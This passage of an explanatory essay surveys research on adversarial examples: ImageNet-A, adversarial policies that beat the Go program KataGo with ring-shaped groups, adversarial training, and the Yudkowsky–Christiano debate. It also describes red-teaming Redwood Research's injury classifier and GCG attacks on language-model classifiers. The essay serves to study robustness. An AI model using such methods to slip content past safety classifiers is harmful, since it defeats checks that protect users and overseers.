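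For dragonflies, this process reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925 after the networks' filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the students' selection. The 8,925 are 11% of the total, but that isn't the networks' error rate, because some of those photographs are blurred or mislabelled. The students could have selected hundreds more than 80, which suggests that the networks got at least three in every thousand dragonfly photographs badly wrong even though the pictures were clear. Such errors are rare, but common enough to find by looking through photographs.

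The finished collection has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could label about 90% of them correctly, so most are far from the human boundary. The photographs are weaker evidence that networks are confident in their errors, because the filter required a low probability for the correct label, which doesn't ensure a high probability for any single wrong one.

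#### Do different networks fail on the same photographs?

The filter guarantees low scores for the networks that did the filtering, so only the scores of other networks are informative. If the other networks' errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, they should have scored about as well as they do on unselected photographs. Ordinary networks classify at least 90% of the usual ImageNet pictures of these classes correctly. The table shows what the other networks scored on ImageNet-A instead.

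| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | about 2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million images | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Networks with different designs therefore shared many of the same errors. The gains from newer designs are harder to interpret, because the filter selected images that ResNet-50 got wrong. A network that works differently would probably score higher even if it were no more reliable in general.

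Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, reached 53.95% with a model that first locates the object. They argue that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds cause much of the difficulty. Much stronger image models have appeared since these scores were published, all in 2021 or earlier, so the scores do not measure how current networks perform.

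The errors that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also suggest that networks rely on the background. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predicted label jumped from frame to frame between unrelated classes such as cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Like the rule about asthma in the pneumonia records, the link between snow and shovels holds in the training data but is wrong for the model's intended use.

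Training on some of the failures didn't correct the others. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%.

Whether these errors count as natural depends on which distribution of images is meant. Nobody altered the photographs, but on a standard measure of the difference between image collections, ImageNet-A is about 50 away from ImageNet's own test set, while ImageNet's validation and test sets differ by 1. ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence about the error rate on photographs like those in training. It does show that ordinary people had already taken and uploaded thousands of pictures on which networks make blatant mistakes.

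### Legal Go positions that beat superhuman programs

The clearest case of confident, blatant and findable errors comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, contains a network that estimates the probability of winning from a given position. The network therefore classifies positions as wins or losses, with its boundary where the estimate is 50%. The true label is the result under perfect play. Nobody can calculate that for most positions, but even amateurs can often see when a large group is about to be captured.

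KataGo learns by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could ask KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see the weights, and it could make only legal moves.

An early attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. The researchers blocked this trick with an extra rule and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo with the extra rule and no search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to be superhuman, the attacker still won about 96% of games. It also won 72%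 of 50 games against KataGo without the extra rule, even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo did not come from being good at Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, so finding the weakness required a lot of computation but was feasible.

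One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. This player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The weakness also exists in other programs. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used the same method to beat several more programs.

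#### Attempts to repair the weakness

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new attacker will always find another. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three fixes by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, and later a few tenths of a per cent. The researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo to beat it. They also built a new program around a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was the cause.

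| Repair | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

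The repairs worked well against attackers already used against the programs. After each round, the retrained KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers as long as it searched at least 16 positions per move, but a new attacker could still win with a slightly different ring. People see only subtle differences between these rings and find the new ones no harder to defend against, so KataGo had evidently not learned the general idea that amateurs pick up quickly.

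The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and training it for longer didn't help. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually be enough. But their results favour the essay's more pessimistic possibility, at least for the networks they tested, the newest of which dates from May 2024.

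The vision transformer's result shows that the convolutional design isn't the cause. This program learned only from games against itself, yet it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. The programs have self-play training in common.

### Do these positions count as natural?

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on repairs, KataGo's developer says the weakness arises because rings are rare when the program plays itself and vary enormously in size, surroundings and the stones inside. In this account, the program plays out plenty of ordinary fights between large groups but too few around rings, and what it learns from the ordinary ones doesn't carry over well. The strong conclusion requires this kind of gap, where a type of input is easy for people, rare in training and available to anyone who wants to produce it.

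The attacker that won 91% of games in the table exploited a different weakness, starting from a more ordinary position. It led KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating an earlier position to stop KataGo from recapturing. The developer notes that similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where they are usually harmless because the moves come in another order. The rare part was the shape's combination with the rule, which almost never affects the result of a game. The network's estimates for these positions didn't change when the developer changed the rule.

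All these positions are natural in the sense that they are legal and unaltered, but the rings are unlikely to occur unless an opponent is looking for them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A test on ordinary games would have missed the rings almost entirely, no matter how superhuman the program's results were.

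KataGo is still very strong in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026), but he had a two-stone head start. He lost the first game heavily and won the second with cautious, conventional play, as 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This closely matches what Wang and colleagues' expert did. The remark shows how widely known the trick has become, though it isn't a test of current networks. The positions that KataGo misjudges were almost absent from its opponents' games until 2022. Now any opponent who has heard of them can deliberately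 produce one, so their frequency in KataGo's own training games no longer indicates how often it will face them.

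## Does adversarial training bring the boundary closer to the human one?

Adversarially trained networks have a flatter boundary that lies farther from ordinary images. This brings it closer to the human boundary only if people would give the same label to every image in the extra space. Adversarial training is based on the assumption that they would.

### Training against the worst case

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed minimising not the loss on the training examples themselves, but the loss after the worst change that an attacker could make to each one:

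min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training input with label y, δ is the attacker's change and L is the loss. The largest change allowed is ε, which for CIFAR-10 is usually 8 steps per colour value.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard procedure. It starts from a small random change to the image and calculates how changing each colour value would affect the loss. It then moves every value 2 steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that is more than 8 steps from the original. After ten rounds of this, training updates the weights with one gradient descent step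 on the altered image, using the original label. Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The earlier example of a cat with a visible feature u = 1 and a faint feature v = 0.1 shows what such a step does. The network's score is u + 20v, so the cat scores 3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 lowers both, to u = 0.8 and v = −0.1. The score falls to −1.2, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 1.46. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on this altered cat raises the weight of u from 1 to about 1.61 and lowers the weight of v from 20 to about 19.92. An ordinary step on the unaltered cat would have raised both weights slightly.

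After three such steps, the cat's score stays positive under every allowed change. Further training keeps turning the boundary towards the line u = 0, which does not depend on v. The faint feature v predicts the label perfectly on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can reverse its sign, so relying on it hurts accuracy in the worst case.

The formula also assumes that the label y stays the same as δ varies, so the model is trained to classify every input within ε of a cat as a cat. If the attacker could change each feature by 1.2, the point (0, 0) would be within reach of both the cat and a dog at u = −1, v = −0.1, and the model would be trained to give that point both labels. A smaller ε can still be too large for examples within ε of the true boundary. For these examples, adversarial training pushes the learned boundary away from the true one.

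### Where robust accuracy stands

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks of a stated size. They test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower its score if someone finds an attack that fools it more often. The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 entry from each selected year, for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

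| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Best of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked their network first in June 2026. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reached a higher accuracy under attack, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their network's ordinary accuracy was 95.76%. So under attack, the best networks still fail on about a quarter of the test images.

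These scores are upper limits, because an undiscovered attack could lower them. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The ten most robust averaged 93.65% accuracy, whereas the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap between similar designs was 17.5 points. (Many of these matches were approximate, but the gap was still 14 points for exact ones.) People classify most of these unaltered images easily, so the extra errors move the boundary away from the human one on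 the kind of images networks are most often used for.

Adversarial training can also make other kinds of error more common. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an exception, because adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the result shows that protection against one set of changes need not extend to others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

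### How robustness grows with computing power

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For a perfect image generator, the main one reduces to

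L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where L is the loss (a mixture of ordinary and adversarial loss), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains however large they become. With good artificial images, the cheapest way to lower the loss was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

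According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training set, so the researchers trained a network with less than a third as many weights on more images. With the same amount of computation, robust accuracy rose by about one point. With more computation, they then reached the record of 73.71%.

The longer-term prediction was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. The record network had needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates the curve almost a billionfold. It also assumes that training methods don't improve. Wu and colleagues' result shows that a change of design can help. Both size and longer training improved their vision transformers' scores. The smaller one scored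 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000, a gain of less than three points from five times as much training.

Ordinary networks also seem to improve with size, at least against attacks that don't search for the worst change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in the number of weights cut the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. These attacks included random noise, geometric masks and common image corruptions, so the result is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can follow the gradient.

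### Attacks that also change what people see

The predicted ceiling is partly due to the assumption that an altered image keeps its label. Under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. When three members of the research team labeled the altered images, they got about 64% right on average, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions.

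The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the altered image showed something else that most of the people and the network agreed on, such as a different animal. The others showed nothing clear. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

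If people could correctly label all the altered images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that no network can be perfectly robust at this attack size. The agreement could be partly luck, because the ceiling is for networks facing attacks designed against them, while the people saw images designed to fool a network. The three participants also worked on the project. Whatever the exact figure, some attacks of 8 steps out of 255 do change what is in the picture, so a network that kept the old label would be wrong by the human standard.

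Most of the network's failures were still mistakes, because the other 1,902 images, 19% of the test set, were recognisable enough to pass the researchers' test.

#### Shortcuts between human categories

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the human boundary more directly. They used ResNet-50 networks to design changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal, then showed each altered photograph to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked which animal it was. The changes had a length of up to 30, measured with colour values between 0 and 1. A change of length 30 spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values shifts each value by about 20 steps out of 255, well above the shift in the usual attack on CIFAR-10. Two different photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't affect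 people's answers.

Image changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected which animal people saw. When changes of length 30 were designed with an adversarially trained network instead, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. The changes could also be designed to make people see a particular animal, which participants then picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of that animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

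Adversarial training had therefore moved the network's boundary closer to the human one in at least some directions. A search for the network's nearest errors now found changes that people noticed and interpreted as the network did. The two boundaries still differed, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as a comparable network did. Many changes half as large as those people needed would still fool the network but not people, which makes them adversarial examples in the ordinary sense. Training against changes of length 3 produced networks that were more useful for altering human judgements than training against length 1, but training against length 10 brought no further gain.

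The experiment also tested only whether people share the network's weaknesses, not whether there are changes that people notice but that don't change the network's output. Salvatore and colleagues' samples suggest that a large mismatch remains, because even the most robust networks confidently classify many images that look like nothing to a person.

#### Is the human boundary a good standard?

Gaziv and colleagues' results show that the human boundary passes fairly close to ordinary photographs, in directions that nobody had found without a network's help. People had been assumed to make no such nearby errors. A network that kept its label for every change of length 30 would be more stable than people, so its boundary would differ from theirs. Copying the human boundary therefore conflicts with removing every nearby change of label once ε is large enough.

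It is also unclear which human judgement should define the human boundary. Someone who sees a picture for a fifth of a second, someone who studies it for a minute and someone who has seen the original may give different answers. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a dog until most people see a cat. "Cat" is correct if the task is to say what the picture looks like, but if the task is to name the animal that was photographed, the correct label is still "dog" and the human boundary is in the wrong place.

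### A classifier that must not miss an injury

Even a small change to a text can change its correct label, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In a project proposed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Redwood Research avoided this problem by asking people to label every adversarial example. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the result.

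A language model continued three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction with one more sentence, and a classifier with 304 million weights had to block any continuation that injured a character. The researchers treated each missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe, and wanted as close to none as possible. They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then replaced some of these with adversarial examples in three stages:

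- 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand
- 12,514 that came mostly from a language model's paraphrases of the handwritten ones
- 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool, which highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score

The classifier blocked a continuation if it estimated the probability of injury at more than about 0.2%. This strict cut-off also blocked roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but because the language model could generate another continuation, the stories that got through were about as good as before.

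| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Missed injuries in ordinary test snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

After adversarial training, finding a failure took about twice as long, but still less than an hour. The rate of missed injuries on ordinary text didn't measurably change, but it was already so low that the 100,033 test snippets contained too few misses to detect an improvement. Halving the rate would have meant one miss instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

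The contractors' later examples tended to be less blatant, with injuries that were only implied. This was partly due to how the contractors worked, because members of the research team used the same tool and found failures with direct injuries. After the paper appeared, one team member spent about 40 minutes writing a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to let it through.

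Ziegler and colleagues hoped to build a system whose failures nobody could find, but they fell well short. This is limited evidence against adversarial training in general, because the classifier was small and didn't learn its adversarial examples well. With the usual 50% cut-off, it would have labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as harmless. The contractors also repeated successful tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once during the final stage, so the training examples covered fewer kinds of failure than you would expect from their number.

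### Yudkowsky and Christiano on ironing out the squiggles

In 2018, four years before the Redwood paper, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, disagreed about whether such methods could ever work. Davis quotes their exchange in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

In a comment on a summary of Christiano's plans for making advanced AI safe, Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking with enough computing power. But he expected the learned function to have "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but receive a label its designers didn't intend. He predicted that when people began trying to build artificial general intelligence by machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent would have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.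 He thought that no physically possible amount of computing power would remove them on its own.

He also worried that a process powerful enough to reproduce human thinking inside a detailed boundary, from human labels alone, might be too powerful for anyone to assume it was neutral. Gradient descent has no aims of its own, but a more capable optimiser might. Christiano replied that he was relying on gradient descent to do the optimising. In his view, the designers specify a test of the behaviour they want and search for a model that does well on it, rather than trying to outline a concept with a few examples.

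Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Their predictions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano was writing about small changes to natural images and set no limit on capacity or data, while Yudkowsky was writing about any input a powerful intelligence could find and about methods efficient enough to compete. A network could resist all small changes, as Christiano expected, and still have the kind of squiggle Yudkowsky had in mind.

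#### Davis's assessment and the main objection

Davis, who calls his own view inexpert, concluded in 2024 that it may be feasible to smooth out the irregularities in the decision boundary. His main evidence was Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, but he also cited an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. Successful attacks on that network had to make changes a person would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. He thinks useful but fragile features and high-dimensional geometry explain most adversarial examples, and that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove them. He added that he didn't want to suggest the problem was solved.

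The essay's first commenter objected that adversarial training treats symptoms. The method requires a description of the attacks the network must withstand, but almost nothing can be ruled out if the attacker is a superintelligent system trying to reshape the world. It also requires correct labels. We can assume that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but we have no similar rule for judging how good a situation is. Asking people to judge every case would be slow and expensive, and the same experiment that encouraged Davis suggests that human judgement also has exploitable errors.

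Another reader doubted that many practical categories have smooth boundaries, since a tiny change to a business plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds. The reply was that a function from plans to profits still exists, however irregular, and the danger is that a network learns one that is accurate for normal plans but wrong for carefully constructed ones. Both points can be right, because an irregular true boundary doesn't make learning impossible, but it does mean that nearby inputs can have different labels. Adversarial training with a fixed ε assumes they share a label, so it would teach some wrong answers.

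#### What the evidence favours

For small changes to images, the results so far support the direction of Christiano's prediction. Larger networks, more data and longer training have all helped raise robust accuracy from 44% to about 75%. If Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolation is right, a network would reach human level on this benchmark with about 10³⁰ operations, which is far beyond any current budget but physically possible. That would contradict Yudkowsky's claim that no available amount of computing power is enough, at least for this narrow kind of attack.

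Yudkowsky's time-bound prediction has held up better. Companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence, and no competitive classifier is known to be free of such errors. Human researchers can still find them with modest tools and without help from a superior intelligence. The closest match to what he described is KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups, which persisted through nine rounds of attack and retraining.

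Recent work on language models partly supports both sides. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it took to adversarially train spam classifiers, built from Pythia language models, until an attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for text that causes an error. A model ten times larger had taken ten times as much computation to train originally, but only about four times as much to defend. Larger models therefore needed less computation for defence relative to their original training, as Christiano would hope. But when the models were trained against a weaker attack that tries random text, none of them reached the target, whatever their size. Size helped only when the training attack was strong enough, so the objection about unknown attacks still stands.
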